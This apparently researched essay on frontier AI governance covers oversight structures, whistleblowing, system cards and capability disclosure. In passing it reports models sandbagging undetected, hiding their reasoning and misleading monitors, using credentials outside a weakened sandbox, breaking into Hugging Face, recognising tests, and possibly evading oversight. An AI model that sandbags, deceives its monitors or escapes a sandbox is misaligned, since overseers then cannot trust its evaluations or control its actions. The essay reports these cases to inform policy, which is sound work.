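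Anthropic created a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who makes sure the company follows its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the October 2024 version of the policy, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough to train or release it, and had to tell the board and the trust before going ahead. If both have to agree, the officer has a veto. Jared Kaplan, who was the officer when that version came out, is one of the founders, so the chief executive would find him harder to ignore than an ordinary employee. He is also one of the people with the most to gain from Anthropic's success. Anthropic has since rewritten much of the policy, but a veto shared between two founders would be a weak check under any version.

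The board can overrule both of them, and it now has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an Anthropic executive, so they are the obvious people for a worried employee to contact.

The same article explains that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which excuses it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. She is a founder and the chief executive's sister. The trust, which was designed to restrain the founders, has therefore made it easier for one of them to help choose directors.

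### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet and Meta are ordinary corporations in which the founders hold most of the votes. Neither has a nonprofit or a trust above its board. Executives can stop a release or a training run, but their chief executive can overrule them. At Meta, the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is also the controlling shareholder.

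The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute could not establish which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of its executives. The institute recommended that the company name an executive risk officer and commission independent audits. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's control at least makes it fairly obvious whom to blame. He could stop a dangerous model faster than Anthropic's trust could if he chose to, but no shareholder vote could prevent him from releasing one.

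### Staff as a check

Committees and trusts depend on someone, usually an employee, telling them about problems. In 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI staff argued in an open letter that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could not overcome AI companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight. CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reports that they also complained about the lack of protection for whistleblowers. California has since protected some of them by law.

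The institute's reviewers graded nine companies on governance and accountability, a category that includes whistleblowing policies and how companies have treated people who spoke up. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+, and the other five got a D- or an F. The institute told all three Chinese companies in the index, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, to establish and publicise a whistleblowing policy.

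The reviewers thought Meta's written policy was reasonable, but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that bars someone from criticising the company. Such agreements can keep people quiet even when nobody enforces them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he had given up his shares to stay free to criticise it. OpenAI released former staff from most of these agreements soon afterwards, but until then only those who could afford to lose their shares were free to criticise the company.

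### The dismissals at OpenAI

The institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, so OpenAI's grade does not reflect its dismissal of three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. OpenAI first told AFP that an investigation had confirmed they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*).

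*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes the posts and the letter to the Safety and Security Committee in which the researchers gave their side on 8 October. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its AI agents were thinking. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

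OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company gave few further details.

The two sides seem to agree that the issue was contact with outside organisations, but to disagree about whether it broke the rules. OpenAI has secrets to protect, and any company might dismiss someone who passed them on. It had also tolerated a lot of public criticism. Balesni had posted in September that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. A day later Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Both kept their jobs for another few weeks, which counts against the simplest version of the researchers' story, that OpenAI dismissed them for speaking out.

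However, a company that can dismiss the employee who deals with an investigator, without giving written reasons, can discourage everyone who later takes on that role. Wang complained that colleagues would learn they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups. They would learn this even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because the remaining staff cannot see those grounds. OpenAI could have reduced the damage by giving the researchers written reasons and letting Kolter's Safety and Security Committee review the evidence before the dismissals took effect. The committee could then have vouched for the decision without publishing any secrets.

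### The example company's safety officer

A safety officer at the example company finds that the unreleased model has crossed the hacking threshold. The access log shows that 40 engineers have been using it for nine days. What happens next depends on arrangements the company made long before.

| | Weak design | Strong design |
|---|---|---|
| **Whom the officer must tell** | The head of research, who has a deadline to meet | The head of security, the chief executive and the chair of the board's safety committee, in one message |
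| **Who can stop the use** | The chief executive, on the advice of a staff group | The head of security, that day, or the officer if no order has gone out by 6 p.m. |
| **Who can overrule the stop** | The chief executive, at any time | Only the safety committee, by a written vote, and only under the pledge's exception for competitors |
| **What the company records** | The score | The score, the access log, the order, when each person heard, and every request, vote and dissent |
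| **What protects the officer** | A policy against retaliation | The committee must approve any dismissal, with written reasons |

Under the weak design, the head of research asks for a second test, which takes until Wednesday. The staff group meets on Thursday and recommends a stop. On Friday the chief executive decides by phone to let the engineers continue, because a rival is probably doing the same. Three months later the board reads that "capability testing is ongoing". Everybody has followed the procedure. If the model later breaks into another company's systems, the officer's memory will be the only evidence that anyone gave a warning.

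Under the strong design, the engineers lose access by Monday evening. The chief executive can argue with the committee but cannot switch the model back on. If the chief executive tells the engineers to use it anyway, the log will record it, and the company will owe the penalty set in its rewritten pledge. The committee needs directors who are not executives and do not depend on the chief executive for their seats, or it will probably approve whatever it receives.

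Executives might object that one nervous employee could halt the research. Suppose a retest takes two days and nine out of ten alarms are false. For every ten alarms, the company would then lose 18 days' use of the model to false ones, but it would avoid one period of up to three months in which staff used a model that was over the threshold without the board's knowledge. A company that finds 18 days too much to lose should improve the test before it weakens the officer's powers.

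The records could also matter in court. Morrison Foerster advises PBC boards to record in their minutes how they weighed each of the three interests, since shareholders can generally demand to see those minutes. Directors who considered the officer's message and lifted the order would probably be safe, because the law protects an informed decision even if it turns out badly. That protection would not cover directors who never heard about the model, because they made no decision. Shareholders could accuse them of failing to set up any system for hearing about the company's most serious risk. Such claims rarely succeed in Delaware, but the weak design would put the plaintiffs in an unusually strong position at the outset.

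## Disclosing what a released model can do

When a frontier developer releases a model, outsiders learn what it can do mainly from its system card, which some developers call a model card. In this document, the developer reports the tests it ran, the model's limits and the safeguards around it. A few laws now require parts of the system card, but developers still decide most of what goes in.

### Who reads a system card

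In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that a company should work out who will read a report, and what those readers have to decide, before writing it. A benchmark score (a mark on a standard test) may help a researcher or a customer, but they think it is unlikely to mean much to a policymaker. The advice is sound, though they aren't neutral. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, Allison-Hope has it as a client, and the article promotes its disclosure recommendations.

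For a model that is good at hacking, the main readers might need the following:

| Reader | Decision | Useful facts |
|---|---|---|
| Someone using a chatbot | Whether to trust it with a task or a password | Common mistakes and known tricks that fool it, in plain language |
| A business buying access | Whether it is good and safe enough for a particular job | Scores on similar work, failure rates, the requests it refuses |
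| A government | Whether to warn hospitals or change the rules | What an attacker could now do, and how much skill the attacker would need |
| A safety researcher | Whether the developer's conclusions follow from its tests | Methods, number of attempts, detailed results |
| A campaign group | Whether to object, and on whose behalf | Harms so far, who suffered them, and who at the company answers for them |

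Investors need other facts again, about the company's finances.

No single document serves all of these people well. Google's *Model Cards* describes its cards as "technical artifacts designed for developers and other more technical audiences", though it says regulators and ordinary users can learn something from them. One solution is to publish at two lengths. OpenAI put the opening of its GPT-6 Astra card on a separate page, *Safety overview* (2026), and Google DeepMind puts full results in safety reports and summarises them in model cards.

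A short model card tends to give the verdict without the evidence. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes the statement in Google's 14-page card for that model that red-teaming results "satisfied required launch thresholds", and does not find it reassuring. Readers can learn nothing from this statement unless they know what the thresholds were and who set them.

### From model card to system card

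Researchers at Google proposed in 2019 that AI models should come with cards covering performance, safety tests and possible uses, according to Android Police's *Google Gemini's frenzied AI releases seem to sideline AI safety reports*. *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read*, a 2025 newsletter post, credits the idea to Margaret Mitchell and colleagues and compares the card to the "nutrition facts" label on food. The card would have a standard format and cover the model's design, training data and known limitations.

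The post argues that competition has changed what model cards disclose. Developers of the most advanced models now keep their designs secret and write mostly about safety testing. This makes it harder for readers to compare models the way shoppers compare cereals by sugar per 100 grams, because developers rarely run the same test in the same way.

The old format suited a model with one use, such as sorting photographs. A model that can write essays, do a firm's accounts and break into a server can't be described by a short list of intended uses, and even its developer may not know what it can do until somebody tests it, so it is reasonable for the document to focus on safety testing.

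System cards are now also the main evidence of whether developers have kept their promises to governments about disclosure. In 2023, developers promised the White House that they would publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, and Fortune (2025) notes that Google made a similar promise at the Seoul summit in 2024.

### Three cards from autumn 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a major model in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days later. Google published a short card and a safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, and thezvi quotes both at length.

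| | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google, Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Form** | One document of about 210 pages | A web page that OpenAI updates, with a log of changes | A 14-page card and a 217-page safety report |
| **Hacking** | Strongest overall of any model Anthropic has released | Reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold | Google "cannot rule out" that the model, without safeguards, approaches its first threshold |
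| **Reasons to doubt the tests** | Among the best models Anthropic has tested at doing hidden side tasks unnoticed | Can deliberately underperform without detection when testers push it to | Much more aware of being tested than earlier models |

It is hard to tell from these disclosures which model is the most dangerous at hacking. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find unknown flaws and new ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Google's threshold concerns how much a model could help people who are planning serious attacks. A model could meet either threshold without meeting the other. Google's phrase "cannot rule out" could also describe a model just under its threshold or one far below it that Google has tested poorly.

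Anthropic's account of biological risk is easier to use because it describes the model's abilities in terms of the people it could help or replace, which a minister with no scientific training could understand. The company judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new weapon.

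All three companies disclosed some bad news. OpenAI reported that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor because its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, contains less evidence of misbehaviour. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Google could not rule out that Argon approaches a level at which it might evade human oversight. These admissions are to the companies' credit, but the companies still chose the tests, and Anthropic states that it ran most of its evaluations in-house.

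### What a capability disclosure should contain

Suppose the example company has put its precautions in place and decides to sell its stronger model, which writes working attacks for 60 of 100 known flaws. The model's system card should cover seven things.

A disclosure should start with the test and its limits. The example company should admit that its test uses only known flaws, and that the model may have read about some of them during training. It should also report whether the test is saturated, meaning that it has become too easy. Anthropic handled this well when a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with a threshold for manipulating people. The test appeared saturated and used simulated targets, so Anthropic called the result inconclusive.

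A reader also needs to know how hard the testers tried. Stein-Perlman wishes companies would report their results "and explain how they interpret" them, and would also like better elicitation, though that takes more resources. The easiest form of elicitation is to try again. If a model has a 0.2 chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it fails ten times in a row with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so it solves the problem within ten attempts with probability about 0.89.

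The number of attempts a model gets at each flaw can change its score. Suppose the example company's model always solves 41 of the 100 flaws, solves 21 one time in five, and never solves the other 38. With one attempt at each flaw, it would score about 41 + 0.2 × 21, or 45. With ten attempts, it would score about 41 + 0.89 × 21, or 60. With a hundred, it would score about 62, the most it can reach.

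All of these scores are correct, but they suit different readers. A business that needs the model to get a job right on the first try should look at the score of 45. A hospital should look at the 60 or 62, because someone attacking it can usually see whether an attack has worked and try another if it hasn't. The company should therefore publish at least two scores.

### How sure a score of 60 is

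The score also needs a margin of error, because the company could have picked a different 100 flaws and got a slightly different score. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary, is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or about 0.049. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way. Wilson's method, which works better for small samples, gives a 95% interval from 50.2 to 69.1.

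The lower end of the interval is only just above the company's threshold of 50. The more cautious Clopper–Pearson method puts it at 49.7, below the threshold. A model whose true success rate was exactly 50% would score 60 or more by luck about 3% of the time. Both methods also assume that the flaws are independent. If 30 of them came from the same web browser, the real uncertainty would be larger.

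The example company can't use this as an excuse, because its framework goes by the score itself. Uncertainty matters more just below the threshold. A model that scored 45 would have an interval from about 36 to 55, so its true success rate might well be above the threshold, and the company could still use it without any precautions. A more careful rule would require precautions whenever the upper end of the interval is above 50, which for 100 flaws means any score of 41 or more. The company could also narrow the interval by testing more flaws. With 400, a success rate of 60% would have an interval of about 55 to 65.

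OpenAI gives 95% intervals for some of its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Intervals matter less when a test is large. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published software flaws, Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, rediscovered 81.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The margin on each figure is less than two points, so luck in choosing the flaws does not explain the gap.

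### Comparisons, safeguards and suspicion

Most readers don't know whether a score of 60 is high. If they knew that the company's previous model scored 20, they could see that the ability has grown quickly, and they would learn more from a comparison with people. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had expert teams use the model on a biology task and asked graders how long the work would have taken without it. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the answer as 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The graders' estimate deserves less trust than a timed trial, but a non-specialist can understand it immediately.

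Benchmark scores are comparable only if the test stays the same. The Michael Dukakis Institute reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. In late October, Google announced that its newest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, led the index with 59. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google’s new AI model*, Astra was behind it. Artificial Analysis had revised the index in between, so the two scores are on different scales, and a reader who compared them directly would wrongly conclude that Astra was ahead.

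The card should also state what the threshold was before the test. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2's biology results did not reach its next threshold, and thezvi asks for "clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold." Anthropic weighs many results together instead of relying on one number, which is defensible when each test is weak. But readers cannot check the verdict if no result would clearly have changed it. The example company's number is clear, but a single test may be a poor basis for the decision.

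Testing a model with its safeguards off measures its underlying capability, which is what a thief who copied the model would get, while testing it with safeguards on measures what an ordinary customer would get. Anthropic says throughout its card which version it tested, and Google says it measured Gemini 4 Carbon's hacking scores without guardrails, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026).

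Retries matter for safeguards too. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23%. In these attacks, the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have about a 98% chance of getting through at least once at the old rate and 19% at the new one. That's a big improvement, but 19% is still far higher than the 0.21% risk from a single attempt. For jailbreaks, OpenAI reports success by the number of attempts and counts the defence as successful only if it holds every time, and other developers should do the same.

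The seventh item is any sign that the model suspected a test. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5. It also said it suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The model may have become much safer, better at recognising a trap, or both, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

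The example company could fit its whole disclosure on one page. Its case is invented, including the figures below, some of which are new.

| Part | What the company publishes |
|---|---|
| Test and limits | The model tried to write working attacks for 100 known flaws. The test does not measure whether it can find new flaws, and it may have read about some of these in training. |
| Effort | The model scored 45 with one attempt at each flaw and 60 with ten. |
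| Uncertainty | The 95% interval for the ten-attempt score is 50 to 69. |
| Comparison | The previous model scored 20 under the same conditions, with an interval of 13 to 29. Human specialists with one working day for each flaw scored 35. |
| Threshold | The company set it at 50 before the test. The model is over it, so the precautions listed in the card apply. |
| Safeguards | The model scored 60 with safeguards off, 8 with them on, and 19 with them on when hired testers tried to get round them. |
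| Suspicion | The model mentioned a possible test in 140 of 1,000 attempts. It succeeded in 44% of those and 45% of the others. |

The last row is mildly reassuring, because a model hiding its ability would probably do worse when it suspected a test. But the row is weak evidence about a model that suspects a test and doesn't mention it.

Companies can reasonably object to some of this disclosure, because a detailed account of how testers drew out a dangerous ability could teach attackers to do the same. Companies may also want to protect trade secrets, which thezvi reports is why Google kept its description of its safeguards vague. But nothing in the table above would help an attacker much, and a company can publish every figure while leaving out the prompts, the attack code and the workings of its safeguards.

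### Late and missing cards

In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a model card. A spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that the documents were "forthcoming", but a week later Google still hadn't published any. Android Police reported that Google was treating the model as experimental, but that Gemini 2.0 Flash also had no card, even though Google did not class it as experimental. The 2.5 Pro card was six pages long when it arrived, and Fortune reported that an AI governance expert called its information on safety tests "meager". Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had gone back on its commitments.

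The argument was partly about labels. Fortune also reported that OpenAI would publish no safety report for its GPT-4.1 model because it was "not a frontier model". That may have been fair, since OpenAI had stronger models by then, but companies can choose whether to call their own products "frontier" or "experimental". A better trigger for publication would be the day the first outside customer gets access. This matters more now because Google released Argon and Carbon first to selected cybersecurity partners, which makes it hard to say which day counts as the release.

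Google has improved since then. Its report on Argon is many times longer than the 2.5 Pro card, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists dozens of cards. But the list gives only the most recent date for each card, so the entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro, dated 27 June 2025, does not show the delay. OpenAI's log for Astra is better. It records, for instance, that on 22 September OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had set the test up wrongly.

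The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven companies had reported about testing their models for biological and chemical weapons capabilities. It found that Anthropic had reported more than ten evaluations, with comparisons to both human and AI performance; Google DeepMind had given a moderate level of detail; and DeepSeek had reported nothing. The comparison dates from July 2025, and all of these companies have released newer models since.

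### Favourable comparisons

A model card can be published on time and still flatter the model. Anthropic promoted Mythos 5.2 as its most capable model for finding software vulnerabilities, citing its 10.2% lead over Opus 5.5 on a test of 1,829 flaws. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) points out that a footnote describes the two as roughly on par on Anthropic's other evaluations. The lead on that test is real, but a customer who read only the headline would overestimate the difference between the models.

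Google drew a similar complaint from thezvi, who wrote that its safety report on Argon switched between two older Gemini models for comparison, depending on the measure, so that Argon always won. Google also reported that its Chrome team had found Carbon more than ten times better at producing high-quality fixes than "another lab's large frontier model". It did not name the other model, so outsiders cannot check the claim. OpenAI gave no score for Astra's predecessor on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions on which Astra trailed two of Anthropic's models.

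These are ordinary marketing habits, and none of the companies seems to have published a false number. They matter because buyers and journalists use the same figures to judge how dangerous a model is. A simple remedy is for companies to choose the tests and comparison models in advance and publish every result, including unremarkable ones.

### What the transparency reviews found

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, found that almost all leading frontier developers publish results on capability benchmarks, such as tests of general knowledge and programming, but that reporting on benchmarks for safety, fairness and similar concerns "remains sparse". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases where AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. More people are using AI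 and looking for incidents, so the rise does not show that the systems became more harmful.

The report also gives average scores from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they publish about their most general models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The average can also fall when the index adds secretive companies or harder questions, so the 18-point drop may not be due entirely to companies publishing less. The largest gaps were in training data, computing resources and the effects of models after release, so a developer could score badly even if it reported its capability tests very well.

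For its 2026 review, Partnership on AI examined what 13 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, do after releasing a model. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) summarises the results. The reviewers used more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports from or about the developers to check how well each one shared information on usage, supported research into social effects, reported incidents and passed on users' feedback. They split these four practices into 19 activities. Several leading developers are working out what to share and how, while the rest are slow to follow. The public now knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but not how common harms and serious incidents are.

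A system card cannot fill that gap, because the developer writes it before most customers have used the model. Some companies publish other documents later. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse it had disrupted, including a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali, as Allison-Hope and Wallace describe. Case studies like this help governments and security teams recognise similar threats, but they don't show how many others Anthropic missed.

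As a more modest step, the example company could update the card three months after it began selling the stronger model. It could add the number of accounts it had closed for attempted hacking, the number of attacks it knew the model had helped with, and how it had counted them. The count would be too low, but it would still give the hospital's security manager a better idea of the danger than a score of 60.

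## Disclosing unreleased models and research results

A developer publishes a system card when it releases a model, but its staff may have been using the model for months by then. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company had already spent several weeks using the model to find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and many of its partner companies had also been using it for weeks.

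An unreleased model can still do harm. A thief can copy it, staff can use it to build a stronger successor, and a test can harm outsiders, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarises an Axios report that some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If so, a developer can't justify silence on the grounds that it hasn't released the model. California already requires large developers to send the state confidential reports on the risks of internal use, but the hospitals and banks that might be harmed can't read them.

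### Before and during training

In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to assess the risks of their models "before and during training", though only "as appropriate". *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists eight kinds of information that could make this promise useful to outsiders. Governments had been learning about powerful new models from the companies' own announcements, which left them no time to prepare. With a few months' warning, a cybersecurity agency could plan its response and outside testers could set aside time.

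If the example company had followed this advice before training its stronger model, it might have disclosed the information below. The figures are invented, and the split between the two columns is a suggestion.

| Subject | For the public | For a government or an outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | The quarter in which training should end | The start and end dates |
| Computing power | About four times as much as for the last model | The number of operations, and where the data centres are |
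| Training data | Whether it includes biological sequences or attack code | The main sources, and the steps taken against tampering |
| Expected capability | A hacking score of 30 to 45, against a threshold of 50 | How the company made the forecast |
| Monitoring | Hacking tests a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through | Each result within two days |
| Security | Whether it meets the company's own framework | The measures that protect the model from thieves |
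| Testing | Who will test the model, and for how many weeks | The testers' budget and access |

Belfield points out that these facts can be checked against one another. More computing power, longer training and more data usually produce a more capable model. If the company reported four times the computing power and forecast no improvement, a government would have good reason to ask why.

Forecasts can also be wrong, so the tests during training matter. Suppose the model scores 24, 35 and 48 at the three checkpoints. The last score is already above the forecast, with a quarter of the training left. The company can book an evaluator and bar staff from the model before it crosses the threshold. Without these tests, the company would not learn that the forecast was wrong until the finished model scored 60, and by then 40 engineers might be using it.

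Companies object that this kind of disclosure creates paperwork and could help spies. The paperwork should be modest, since a company about to spend a large sum on a training run already knows its dates, budget and test plans. To avoid helping spies, Belfield proposes that companies publish only whether their security is good enough and tell their home government the rest. A data centre's location is harder to hide anyway, since satellite images can show its gas turbines.

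The objection about trade secrets is stronger. A rival can use dates and computing power to estimate when the next model is coming and what it cost. Belfield mostly says that the commercial harm of disclosure must be weighed against the benefits to society, which leaves the objection largely unresolved. Telling the public which quarter a model is due and the government the exact day would give schools and hospitals most of what they need. It would also avoid the antitrust problem that companies face when they pass such information privately to a few competitors.

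*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests a different way of dividing the information. Only governments would learn how a company trains its models. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all learn about dangerous capabilities, safeguards, accidents and near misses, but a developer would receive these reports only if it contributed its own, which would give companies a reason to join. The paper acknowledges that the two categories can overlap, because a technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage.

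### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay development apply only to models that could dramatically speed up AI research, so outsiders can't tell when those promises apply unless Anthropic reports how good its models are at research. Scores on programming tests are a poor guide to research ability, because a researcher also has to decide which experiments are worth running.

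One measure is the computing power a model uses to reach a result, compared with what human experts use. The example company could give its model and 20 of its researchers the same set of problems. If the best researcher needed 900 hours on a chip to reach a given result and the model needed 300, the model would be three times as efficient.

An AI that makes a company's experiments three times as fast speeds up its research as a whole by less than that. Suppose a new model takes nine months to develop, including three months of experiments. If the AI cuts the experiments to one month, the new model arrives after seven months. The company should publish both the threefold speedup and the two months saved. The speedup alone could cause undue alarm, and the time saved alone could hide how quickly the AI's research skill is growing.

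Outsiders would also need to know what share of experiments the AI designed, how many of these a person reviewed, and how often the AI did something its instructions didn't allow. An outside evaluator should choose the test problems. Otherwise the company could pick ones its model is good at, or ones it is bad at if a high score would trigger a delay.

### Choosing who learns what

Different facts about a model need different levels of disclosure, but companies tend to make a single decision for the whole model. The example company can choose one of four levels for each fact.

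| Level | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Publish in full | The fact would give attackers little help and reveals no real trade secret. |
| Publish without the method | Many people need to act on the result, but the method would help attackers or rivals. |
| Tell only governments or evaluators | Even the result would show attackers where to look, and only a few people can fix the problem. |
| Withhold for now | The company hasn't confirmed the result, or nobody outside could use it yet. |

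The company should start from full publication and ask four questions, moving down the table only when an answer requires it.

1. Would the fact help attackers? The comparison should be with what they could already find out for themselves.
2. Would it give defenders time? A warning is worth much more to people who can do something about it.
3. Can anyone check it? If the public can't, the company should show its evidence to somebody who can before it makes an announcement.
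4. Does it expose a real trade secret? Something a rival could copy for profit counts, but embarrassment doesn't. A trade secret is a reason to keep details from the public, though not from an evaluator who has agreed to keep them confidential.

The hardest cases are facts that help both attackers and defenders. How to disclose them depends largely on how many people have to act. A company can quietly tell the one team that maintains a piece of faulty software and wait for the repair, but a secret warning can't reach every bank and hospital if they all have to replace something.

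The procedure gives these results for the example company in the months before it sold its stronger model. The last three facts were not mentioned earlier.

| Fact | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored 60, and 40 engineers used it for nine days without the precautions | Publish in full | Attackers learn little, and an evaluator can check the test and the access log. |
| The prompts and tools that testers used | Tell only the evaluator | They would help anyone who has a similar model. |
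| The model found an unknown flaw in software that hospitals use | Tell only the software's maintainers and the government's cybersecurity agency until there is a repair | A few people can fix it, and publicity would put every hospital at risk first. |
| The model is three times as efficient as the best researcher | Publish without the method | The ratio matters to everyone, but the research problems reveal the company's plans. |
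| The model may have found an attack on a common form of encryption, but staff haven't reproduced it | Withhold for 14 days | A false alarm would be costly, and two weeks is enough to find out. |

A company should set a review date for anything it doesn't publish in full and name a person who must justify any further delay. Otherwise, a temporary delay could easily become permanent.

### Claude Mythos Preview

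Anthropic used several of these levels at once for Claude Mythos Preview. It announced that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, but published technical details only for some that the software's maintainers had already repaired. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others, so that they could search their own software for flaws.

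For many of the unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, so attackers can't use it to find the flaw. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can check that it matches the hash. A match will prove that Anthropic had described the flaw in April, but not that the flaw is serious or even real.

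Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and published an update after 45. That May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that checking and repairing them now took longer than finding them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures for open-source software. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of repairs for 97, or about 6%. Publishing all the details then would have exposed users to attacks through the 1,499 flaws not known to be repaired.

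Bruce Schneier and David Lie argued in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that Anthropic could have told the public more, and complained that it had shown only "a highlight reel". Anthropic reported that contractors had checked 198 of the model's findings and agreed with its severity ratings 89% of the time, but not how often the model raised a false alarm. The false alarm rate would not have helped an attacker, and without it nobody could tell how much human work the model still needed. Schneier and Lie also objected that a private company was deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. They wanted independent audits, and access for specialists in neglected areas such as medical devices.

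Outsiders were able to check some of the claims. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, called it "a step up" from earlier models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks and found that the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend at writing working attacks (likely range: three to 13 months).

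Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Twenty-one large organisations reported 262% more serious flaws in May 2026 than in their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Anthropic could have settled the question by giving an older model the same budget and publishing both results.

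The seven-month figure also suggests roughly how much time Anthropic could gain by restricting the model. If the trend held, ordinary frontier models would reach the same level around November 2026. At the pace of the first 45 days, repairing the remaining open-source flaws would take almost two years, although that pace was probably unusually slow. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the US, Britain and three allies already thought it impossible to confine such abilities to well-meaning users.

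Anthropic widened access in stages instead of waiting for every repair. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations in June and opened three levels of access to qualifying security professionals in October. This seems a sensible compromise, since a small team that maintains hospital software needs the model at least as much as Apple does.

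### Weaknesses in encryption

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced two attacks on 1024-bit RSA, an outdated form of encryption. RSA relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to produce a very large number. The Russian news article *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that AI agents, working with researchers in California and France, improved the best known attack on some digital signatures 1,600-fold. The agents and researchers also cut the average cost of breaking each further key 30-fold when an attacker breaks many together.

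Disclosing the attacks was a fairly easy decision. They don't threaten modern systems, which use keys of 2,048 bits or more, so the announcement mostly warned people who should already have switched to longer keys. The outside researchers could also check the work.

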